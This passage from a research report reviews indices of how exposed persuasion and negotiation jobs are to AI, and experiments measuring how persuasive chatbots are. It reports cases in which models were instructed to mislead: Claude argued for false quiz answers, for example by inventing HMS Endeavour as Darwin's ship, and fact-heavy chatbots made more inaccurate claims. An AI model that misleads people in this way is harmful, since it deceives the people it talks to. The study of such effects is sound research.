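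Songül Tolan and co-authors based their 2021 index on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. It links benchmarks such as ImageNet, for image recognition, and RoboCup, for robot football, to 14 cognitive abilities, and links those abilities to 59 kinds of work task. This ties the score to what AI researchers are testing, but persuasion can affect it only through benchmarks that draw on the abilities persuading requires. Persuasion is much harder to test than photograph labelling because a good test needs an audience whose opinions might change.

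### The 50 percent test

The most widely used index of the language-model era comes from Eloundou and her co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. They asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality. Raters chose between these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | A language model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse |
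| E1 | A chatbot alone would halve the time |
| E2 | A chatbot alone would not, but additional software built on it would |

Tasks that needed image capabilities had a separate label, E3, which the researchers merged with E2 in their analysis. They then calculated three measures for each occupation. The first, α, is the share of tasks labelled E1. The second, β, is α plus half the share labelled E2, and the third, ζ, is α plus the full E2 share. With human raters, the averages across occupations were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46.

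Eloundou and her co-authors labelled the plainly physical activities themselves. Contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest, and GPT-4 separately rated all 19,265 tasks. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors came from a narrow range of occupations and might misjudge unfamiliar work.

On direct exposure, the humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 percent of the time. Each gave E1 to only about 15 percent of tasks, so random labeling at that rate would produce about 75 percent agreement (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was 0.22. On β the correlation was higher, at 0.59, but the ratings matched only 65.6 percent of the time. Eloundou and her co-authors found high agreement once they averaged the task ratings by occupation. The index is therefore more trustworthy for comparing whole jobs than for judging whether a model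 can do a particular task, such as negotiating a lease.

### Conflicting instructions about negotiation

In the full rubric, Eloundou and colleagues told raters to give E0 to any task that "requires a high degree of human interaction (for example, in person demonstrations)". The example suggests they had physical presence in mind, but the rule is broader. A rater who took it literally would give E0 to selling insurance by telephone, and perhaps by email, however persuasive the model was.

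In the worked examples at the end of the same rubric, the recommended label for "Negotiate purchases or contracts" is E2. The explanation is that each party could write out its point of view and a language model could then resolve any disputes, although many people would have to accept the new tools. The model in this example acts as a mediator, as in O*NET's definition of negotiation. The label therefore doesn't reflect any judgement about how well a model would bargain for a buyer against a seller, which is what purchasing agents do.

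Eloundou and her co-authors did not study disagreements between raters rigorously, but they noticed that humans and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck" on certain tasks. These included meetings and negotiations, where a model might help in theory but several people would have to change their habits or expectations. Counselling was also difficult because norms call for human judgement or empathy. These are reasons people might not adopt a model, but the time test was meant to measure technical capacity regardless of adoption.

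The definition of quality also makes the exposure rating depend partly on adoption. A model's help preserves quality if the recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This works well for a spreadsheet. But suppose a tenant would accept a rent increase from a human agent and resent the identical message from a chatbot. By this definition, the chatbot's message is lower in quality because the tenant cares that a chatbot sent it, so the task gets E0.

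The letting agent introduced earlier shows how much the label for social tasks can matter. Drafting leases and answering enquiries make up 0.45 of the job, and persuading and negotiating make up 0.35. If the written tasks get E1 and showing flats gets E0, the scores are:

| Label for persuading and negotiating | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| E2 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
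| E1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If one careful rater applied the rule about human interaction and another copied the worked example, their scores on the middle measure would differ by 0.175, even if they agreed about what a language model can do.

### Public relations specialists in 2013 and 2023

Frey and Osborne gave public relations specialists, whose job is to persuade people, a 0.18 probability of automation. On the human-rated β measure, the same occupation scores 80.6 percent, the fourth-highest figure of any occupation. The two numbers are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that expert opinion on persuasion reversed within ten years.

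The 0.18 refers to the whole job, and the experts had given a 0 to any job with even one task that machines could not do. The 80.6 percent is a share of tasks, some of which get half credit. A task counts if a model halves the time a *person* spends on it.

The 80.6 can be broken down from the published figures. The same occupation scores 66.7 percent on α, so two thirds of its tasks are labeled E1. The other 13.9 points come from E2 tasks, which count half, so 27.8 percent of the tasks are E2 and about 5.5 percent are E0. A publicist could therefore draft press releases and speeches in half the time and still do some work that no machine can do alone. Both a high β and a 2013 label of 0 would be correct for that job, so the rise from 0.18 to 80.6 percent could have occurred without any change in how people viewed persuasion.

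Eloundou and colleagues also tested which skills go with exposure, but they left out persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness. They regressed their exposure scores on the importance of O*NET's ten basic skills, plus programming, which they added because they already knew that the models could code. On the β measure, writing had a coefficient of 0.47 and programming 0.62, while science (−0.23) and critical thinking (−0.20) went with lower exposure. Speaking had a coefficient of 0.13, which may include part of any effect of persuasion, because jobs that need a lot of speaking often need a lot of persuasion too.

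### Old labels inside newer measures

Researchers still use the 2023 scores. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses them to rank 923 occupations, with group averages from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computing and mathematics. Other researchers have kept the time test but changed the threshold. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) describes an index that uses language models to assess whether AI could save at least 25 percent of the time on tasks that British workers report in surveys. If a model cuts the time needed to prepare and conduct a negotiation by a third, the task counts as exposed under the British test but not under the American one.

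The 2023 ratings also affect an index meant to reflect actual behaviour. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure of "observed exposure", based on what people use Claude for at work. A task gets a positive score only if it has at least 100 observations in the sample and a β of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. About 44 percent of tasks have a β below 0.5.

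If GPT-4 rated a sales task E0 in 2023, the task's observed exposure is zero, even if thousands of salespeople ask Claude for help with closing deals. This is a serious weakness for studying social tasks, because the 2023 rubric directed raters towards E0 when a task involved a lot of human interaction. A researcher could mistake the zero for evidence that nobody uses AI for that kind of persuasion.

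### Newer models, same rubric

One way to update the 2023 scores is to give the same rubric to a newer model, but the results depend on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models score identical tasks with that rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57 percent.

*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the research from Yin's university, Northwestern, lists the models as the original GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. It gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. In a commentary for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the same range as a share of *occupations* with high direct exposure. The Northwestern version fits better with the paper's statement that mean exposure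 differed 3.6-fold. The 14 percent also matches the average direct exposure that Eloundou and her co-authors got from GPT-4, so part of the gap may come from comparing an old model with newer ones.

The models' ratings differed most visibly for a group of occupations that included advertising managers and chief executives. Both jobs involve a great deal of persuasion, but they also involve so much else that this is only weak evidence that persuasion is the source of the disagreement. Accountants, who do less persuading, showed the same pattern, with a high rating from Claude 4.5 and a much lower one from Gemini 2.5.

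Yin and colleagues object that the method is circular, because the technology under study is used to measure its own reach. For a social task such as "persuade hesitant applicants to sign", the model gives a rating without having tried to persuade any applicants. Its rating depends on what people have written about AI and persuasion, and on how it was trained to describe its own abilities. A new model may give a different rating because AI has become more persuasive, because opinion has changed, or because its developer has trained it to be more modest, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

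Language models sometimes agree more closely than this. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated 17,951 occupation-task pairs on how far AI could learn the task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through rewards for successful attempts. Each model gave a score of zero to between 42.8 and 43.9 percent of tasks, and their average scores for the rest were 52.0, 52.1 and 59.6. The rubric has a "physical gate" that screens out tasks requiring a body, which probably explains much of the agreement.

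In the same work, the new scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 β measure, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among tasks that passed the physical gate. Most of the apparent agreement comes from both indices rating physical tasks as beyond language models. They agree far less about desk work and conversation, where most persuasion and negotiation takes place, though they measure different things and need not match.

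### Simulated workers and direct tests

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, replaced the single label with a simulation. A language model plays a worker, breaks a task into steps, and estimates how long each step takes and how much time a chatbot would save on it. The researchers ran this three times per task and took the median. By this method, workers in 46.6 percent of occupations could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of their tasks, compared with 68.7 percent under a conventional rubric.

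Restaurant reservations show where the difference comes from. Under the rubric, the estimated saving for receiving and recording reservations was 80 to 100 percent. The simulated worker went through the steps, including calling people back when a table came free, and concluded that a standalone chatbot would save less than 25 percent because it wasn't connected to the restaurant's systems.

Live interaction was a recurring reason for low scores, along with physical work, privacy and access to proprietary software. It limits a chatbot that waits for typed questions, but would not limit a voice agent on the telephone in the same way. A low score on these grounds is a judgement about the product and leaves open whether the underlying model could win an argument with a customer. The rubric that the researchers used for comparison gives emotional work lower scores, since its lowest level is for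 tasks that are typically "highly physical, deeply emotional, or restricted by legal requirements".

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) tried to test the skills themselves. They gave four language models 263 written exercises covering all 35 O*NET skills and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Social skills averaged 57.3, compared with 73.2 for mathematics and 71.8 for programming. Social perceptiveness, at 51.5, was among the five lowest. Persuasion and negotiation were not in the bottom five or the top two, so both scored between 51.5 and 61.7. Jadhav and Danve concluded that these skills belong to a group where AI assists people because it cannot reproduce "nuanced human communication".

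The evidence for that conclusion is very weak. The negotiation exercises presented scenarios with several parties and required strategic thinking, but nobody bargained with the models. A program scored the answers for completeness, depth and signs of reasoning, without checking whether they were right. Longer answers tended to score higher, so the models did better on hard exercises (61.0) than on easy ones (53.2), which Jadhav and Danve call an artefact. Reading comprehension had the second-lowest score of any skill, at 45.5. It is implausible that reading is among the things language models do worst, and this casts doubt on the social scores too, because the same program produced them. The models tested were also well behind the best available in April 2026.

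### An open index from 2026

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) has the rubric with the most detailed instructions on social tasks. It used seven open-weight models to rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. The prompt told the models to rate each task on the assumption that a 2026 AI agent can browse the web, edit documents and send messages with the worker's approval. The threshold was again halving the time a task takes.

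A task gets E0 if more than half of it depends on in-person interaction that text or computer work cannot replace. It also gets E0 if the main constraint is "real time interpersonal dynamics", as in giving a speech. But "outlining negotiation strategies" is an example of E1. In the main version of the method, the model splits each task into steps and labels the task by the steps that take up most of the time.

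A purchasing agent might spend ten hours on a contract. If six hours go to research and drafting and four to in-person talks, AI could plausibly halve the total, and the task could get E1. If preparation takes four hours and the talks take six, even instant preparation would save only 40 percent, so the task gets E0. If the agent bargains entirely by email, the task might get E1 in either case. This rubric comes closer than the earlier ones to Frey and Osborne's 2023 distinction between persuading in person and at a distance. But its instructions include that distinction, so the resulting scores are not independent evidence for it.

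Mouchel and colleagues found that most of the difference between their labels and GPT-4's from 2023 lay in tasks that would need additional software or image capabilities. GPT-4 had put 41.4 percent of tasks in this group, and the newer models put only 12 to 24 percent there. The number of exposed workers therefore depends heavily on how much credit such tasks get. The figures below are for US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5, using the version of the new index that makes no adjustment for Claude usage:

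| Credit for tasks needing further tools | 2023 index | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Mouchel and his co-authors point out that no data can settle how much credit E2 tasks should get. The 2023 rubric used negotiating purchases as an example of E2, so how much that task adds to an occupation's score depends on the same arbitrary choice.

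In the version that they did adjust to match Claude usage, some of the largest falls were in physical or real-time work. Court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Software can transcribe speech, so the figure for court reporters may reflect the rubric's treatment of live settings more than any weakness in the technology. Nobody who does these jobs checked the labels, and the models that produced them were much smaller than the frontier systems they were used to rate.

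### The indices side by side

| Index | Date | Source of judgement | Treatment of persuasion and negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 2018 | Crowd ratings of work activities | Negotiation is on the list of activities; no separate score for either skill |
| Webb | 2019 | Overlap of patent and task text | Count only if AI patents use similar words |
| Tolan and co-authors | 2021 | AI benchmarks linked to 14 cognitive abilities | Indirect, through abilities that benchmarks cover |
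| Felten and colleagues | 2021, 2023 | Crowd ratings linking AI applications to 52 abilities | Left out, because neither is an ability |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | Human raters and GPT-4 | E0 under the rule on human interaction; E2 in the worked example of negotiation |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | 2026 | Claude usage, filtered by the 2023 ratings | Zero wherever the 2023 rating was E0 |
| Jadhav and Danve | 2026 | Automatic scoring of written exercises | Both tested, without an audience or an opponent |
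| Wan and colleagues | 2026 | Simulated workers | Live interaction limits the time saved |
| Mouchel and colleagues | 2026 | Seven open-weight models | Preparation can be E1; mainly live or in-person work is E0 |

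## Experiments on AI persuasion

Psychologists and political scientists tested whether language models could change people's minds, which no builder of an exposure index did. By 2026 they had compared models with human persuaders ranging from online crowd workers to world champion debaters. Their results contradict much of what Frey and Osborne assumed about persuasion in 2013, at least for text conversations.

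### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually recruit participants online and ask how far they agree with a statement, on a scale of 0 to 100. They then assign each participant at random to a conversation. In one group, a chatbot argues for the statement. In the control group, a chatbot talks about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Since chance alone decides who joins which group, the groups should be much alike at the start, and a gap between them at the end is probably due to the persuasion:

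effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40%, and the group that hears an argument finishes at 52% while the control group finishes at 42%. The effect is 10 percentage points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without hearing an argument. An average effect of 10 points could mean that the argument moved everyone by 10 points, or that it moved one person in five by 50 points and the rest not at all.

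When the outcome is a choice, the effect in percentage points is the difference between groups in the share of people who make that choice. If 30 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the treatment group sign a petition, the effect is 10 points, but it isn't comparable with 10 points on an attitude scale.

To compare a model with people, researchers add a group that talks to human persuaders. If that group finishes at 48, the human effect is 6 points and the model leads by 4. The lead depends on the people as much as on the model, since bored volunteers are easy to beat. It can also depend on the format. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared text chats with four models to 30-to-60-second videos of human advocates. Only the chatbots could answer objections, so this design cannot separate the effect of the persuader from that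 of the format.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders an incentive to succeed. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of these, 354 had a human persuader, 354 had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their persuader, and 180 worked alone.

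For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Some questions were trivia, some had an invented option, and some were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise. The forecasts had no answer yet, so persuaders argued for or against a recent trend. The 50 most persuasive people earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee, and the most accurate quiz takers could earn the same bonus.

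The main measure was compliance, the percentage of answers that matched the persuader's side:

| Persuader's aim | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5 | 59.9 |
| Towards the right answer | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Towards the wrong answer | 45.7 | 35.4 |

Accuracy is a better measure of the persuaders' influence than compliance, which overstates it because people who worked alone already got 70.2 percent of the questions right. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by 15.1 points to 55.1 percent, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human persuaders. When Claude argued for right answers, its advantage over human persuaders was only 3.5 points of compliance, and this was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues dropped the easiest questions.

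One question was whether Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. A human persuader instructed to mislead wrote that it was the Terrier, after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude told another quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour, and that people mix the two up because he wrote about beagles. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, while the humans wrote 14. It also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", which statistically accounted for part of its advantage, though these words may only be correlated with some other feature of Claude's writing.

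Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly 4 by the tenth question. Nearly all the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had seen through one of its false arguments, their compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. Compliance with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people soon learn to discount a chatbot that misleads them.

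Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, on another 559 people. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first study. It did better than people at promoting wrong answers (34.7 percent against 28.2) but not significantly better overall. So not all early 2025 models were clearly more persuasive than ordinary people, even on a quiz where few participants had any reason to defend their first answer.

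### Personal data, conspiracy theories and elections

Opinions are probably harder to shift than quiz answers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant on social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

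When GPT-4 had these personal details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people without such details. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 percent (1.812 / 2.812) of the comparisons that had a winner. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, but the margin of error ran from −16.2 to +77.3 percent, so it may have had no advantage. People who received the details did no better than people who didn't.

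Much larger experiments later found only a small benefit from tailoring arguments to individuals, though this result looks like strong evidence for it. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write just one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That probably made it less persuasive, because later research attributed most of chatbots' persuasive power to how much information they supply.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested AI persuasion on more firmly held beliefs. They reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, including the claim that the moon landings were faked. As Liu and colleagues point out, GPT-4 was persuading people of the truth, so the study left open whether a model could mislead people equally well.

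In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the three elections, participants exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates. Lin and colleagues found larger effects on candidate preference than video advertisements usually have, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters towards Harris.

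Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that real campaigns might not have the same effect. The comparison with advertising also unfairly favors the chatbots, because everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation, whereas an advertisement has to win the attention of people who are doing something else.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

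The largest study of the subject is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. With so many participants, the researchers could vary the model, its training and its instructions separately:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
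|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

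The figure for computing power is the study's scaling estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 points, so the estimate amounts to

E = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where E is the persuasive effect, C is the computing power used in a model's initial training and C₀ is the amount used for those leading models. Ten times as much gives 12.2 points and a hundred times as much gives 13.8.

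The margin of error around the 1.59-point estimate runs from 1.07 to 2.13, but this range understates the uncertainty for commercial models. The gain was clear among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically (post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, and the data were compatible with no gain. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A forecaster who knew only how much computing power went into a commercial model would therefore have had a poor idea of how persuasive it was.

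A second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, picked the best draft. This method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so using a persuasive chatbot does not require a large company's resources.

The chatbot made more factual claims under all the successful methods. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than plain evidence.

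But the extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The accuracy probably fell because a chatbot that produces claims as fast as it can runs out of good ones. False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though. Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, told Science News: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive.

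Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective settings could shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later.

The study had no human persuaders. Hackenburg and his co-authors predicted in 2025 that if information is what persuades people, a chatbot should beat even very skilled humans in a text conversation, because nobody can type facts as fast as a chatbot can. Some of them tested this prediction in 2026.

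### Tournament winners and elite debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a much stronger human baseline than earlier researchers had. They randomly recruited 132 British crowd workers. They also held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the top tenth to compete. Their third group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

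The debaters chose the ten policy issues that everyone would argue about. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and some live practice. They earned bonuses for each conversation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
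|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Skill matters, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as the crowd workers, but they were still less persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the human groups. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 275 people was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

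The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues then restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

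The AI may argue no better than a good debater and only type faster. Even so, a machine that ties with coached international debaters can plainly persuade, which counts against the idea that persuasion is a barrier to automation. The speed advantage also matters in practice, because nobody who uses a chatbot to sell or campaign has a reason to slow it down.

The result makes it risky to generalise from text to speech. In a spoken conversation, 294 words take about two minutes to say, so the AI would lose much of its speed advantage. The debaters would no longer have to type, and they are trained in speaking. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a test of spoken persuasion, in which a talking AI persuaded people significantly more than a control conversation did. But the test had only 24 participants, who could also read a transcript,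 and it did not compare the AI with human speakers.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

The expert study seems to clash with Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, who pooled earlier comparisons and found that models and people were equally persuasive. A meta-analysis converts the results of different studies to a common scale and averages them. The scale in this case was

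g = (average for models − average for humans) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. The pooled g was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, this would be a lead of half a point for the models.

The average covers twelve comparisons from seven studies, found in a search that ended in May 2025. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In seven of the twelve, the model wrote a single message rather than holding a conversation. The average also includes Liu's quiz and Salvi's debates. The results vary a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

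Neither the AI model, the conversation design nor the subject matter significantly explained these differences on its own. In a statistical model that included all three, single messages scored 0.49 lower than conversations, Claude scored 0.24 lower than GPT-4, and politics scored 0.22 lower than health. Together, the three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies.

This explains less than it seems to, because the statistical model estimates six parameters from only twelve results. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise in the data. The model also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

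Another reason for doubt is that the published coefficients don't match the result of Liu's quiz, the only study in the pool that tested Claude in conversation on a subject other than politics or health. The coefficients for that combination give 0.442 − 0.236 − 0.271 = −0.065, a slight lead for humans. But Liu and colleagues reported that Claude led by 7.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 20, which makes g about 0.38 in Claude's favour.

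Experiments that randomly vary one factor are a better guide to why the results differ. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with single messages from the same model in this way, and found that the conversations were about 50% more persuasive. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found large differences between models, including between two versions of GPT-4o.

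The topic probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. Hölbling and colleagues noticed that human messages tended to be more vivid and personal, while the models relied more on analysis and information. Models may therefore persuade best where people respond to facts, as in policy arguments, and less well where they respond to personal stories.

Given these differences, the two findings are compatible. The meta-analysis drew mostly on older models and single messages and found an average close to zero, while newer models that could write at length in a conversation had an advantage. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of the research up to May 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

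### Changing minds and changing behaviour

O*NET's definition of persuasion covers behaviour as well as opinions, but most of these experiments measured only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both. They had models urge nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions, and counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on the petition's website. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

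Surprisingly, the effect on people's attitudes didn't predict the effect on their behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Providing information was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

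Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a modest correlation. But a plausible reason for the pattern is that the two effects came mostly from different people. Attitudes shifted mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. The attitude experiments test only whether AI can win over sceptics, which is different from getting sympathetic people to act.

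AI's lead over elite debaters in changing attitudes is therefore weak evidence about behaviour. The 2026 expert study also tested behaviour directly by having AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people to give real money to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

This test closely matches the charity appeal at the bottom of O*NET's persuasion scale. It also used text, the AI's natural medium, so the canvassers had to type instead of talking to people as they usually do.

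The higher anchors are further from what researchers have tested. An employee who asks a supervisor to buy office equipment is talking to someone who has a budget to protect and remembers whether the employee's last request was sensible. A lawyer who changes a jury's opinion speaks in person to a group that also hears from the other side. In the experiments, a stranger tries to persuade one person in a few minutes, and no one argues against them. The experiments therefore test brief text exchanges well, but they are a poor guide to persuasion in an office or at a trial.

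The experiments also do not show that models have the other social skills that Frey and Osborne grouped with persuasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which persuaders had to work out what their target knew and wanted before choosing what to tell it. People did better than models at this when the target was a program that reasoned strictly from the facts. The models did better when they were told at the start what the target knew and wanted. A model may therefore persuade well even if it is mediocre at social perceptiveness.

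### What is left of the 2013 barrier

Frey and Osborne expected the social barrier to last another decade or two. It lasted about twelve years for persuasion by text. By early 2025 one model was better than paid members of the public at changing quiz answers, and by 2026 several models were better than world-class debaters at changing opinions on policy.

The experiments also indicate that a machine does not have to pass as human to be persuasive, which undermines that forecast's inference from failed Turing tests. In the quiz study, 91 percent of the people who talked to Claude recognised it as an AI, and it still persuaded them more often than humans did. In Salvi's debates, about three in four participants correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI.

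These experiments do not refute Frey and Osborne's 2023 argument that the barrier now lies in face-to-face contact and long relationships, because none of them tested it. The quiz gives the argument a little support. Claude lost influence within ten questions once people had caught it arguing for something false, and a loss like that would seriously hurt a salesperson who depends on repeat customers. But Claude's influence barely declined when it argued for the truth, so the problem may be dishonesty more than the lack of a relationship.

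The AI in these experiments also did not have to win people's attention, because participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all may be the main limit on AI persuasion outside a survey. A large part of a canvasser's skill is keeping people from closing the door. Trials of AI in sales and debt collection, where people can hang up, test this ability more directly.

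The evidence justifies changing some scores in an exposure index but not others. A score of zero is no longer defensible for a task in which a letting agent persuades hesitant applicants by message, but no experiment has yet shown what the score should be when the agent persuades them while showing them round the flat.

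## Experiments on AI negotiation and mediation

Researchers have studied AI negotiation extensively, but most experiments test bargaining for one side. The evidence on mediation, which is what O*NET's definition describes, comes mainly from one project. A bargainer succeeds by winning a large share of the gains for a client, whereas a mediator has no client and succeeds if both sides accept the outcome. A model could therefore be very good at haggling with suppliers but bad at settling a quarrel between neighbours, yet O*NET rates both on the same scale.

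### Fallbacks, pies and shares

Researchers judge a deal by comparing it with what each side would get without one. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are discussing the rent for a flat. Another applicant has offered the landlord £900 a month, and the tenant could rent a similar flat for £1,000. Negotiation textbooks call these fallback options BATNAs, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any rent between £900 and £1,000 leaves both sides better off than walking away, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. If the other applicant had offered £1,050, the zone would be empty and both sides should walk away.

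The total gain from a deal, or the "pie", is £100 a month wherever in the zone they set the rent. The rent only decides how they divide it:

pie share = (own result − own fallback) / total gain of both sides

At £960, the landlord's share is (960 − 900) / 100 = 60 percent, and the tenant's is 40 percent.

When the two sides are negotiating over more than one issue, they can also make the pie larger, which researchers call value creation. Suppose a two-year lease is worth an extra £30 a month to the landlord and costs the tenant only £10 a month in lost flexibility. Agreeing to it raises the pie from £100 to £120 a month. If the rent also drops to £945, the landlord gains £75 and the tenant £45, so both do better than before. To find such a trade, each side has to learn what the other cares about, but both have reasons to hide their priorities.

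### Systems built for a single game

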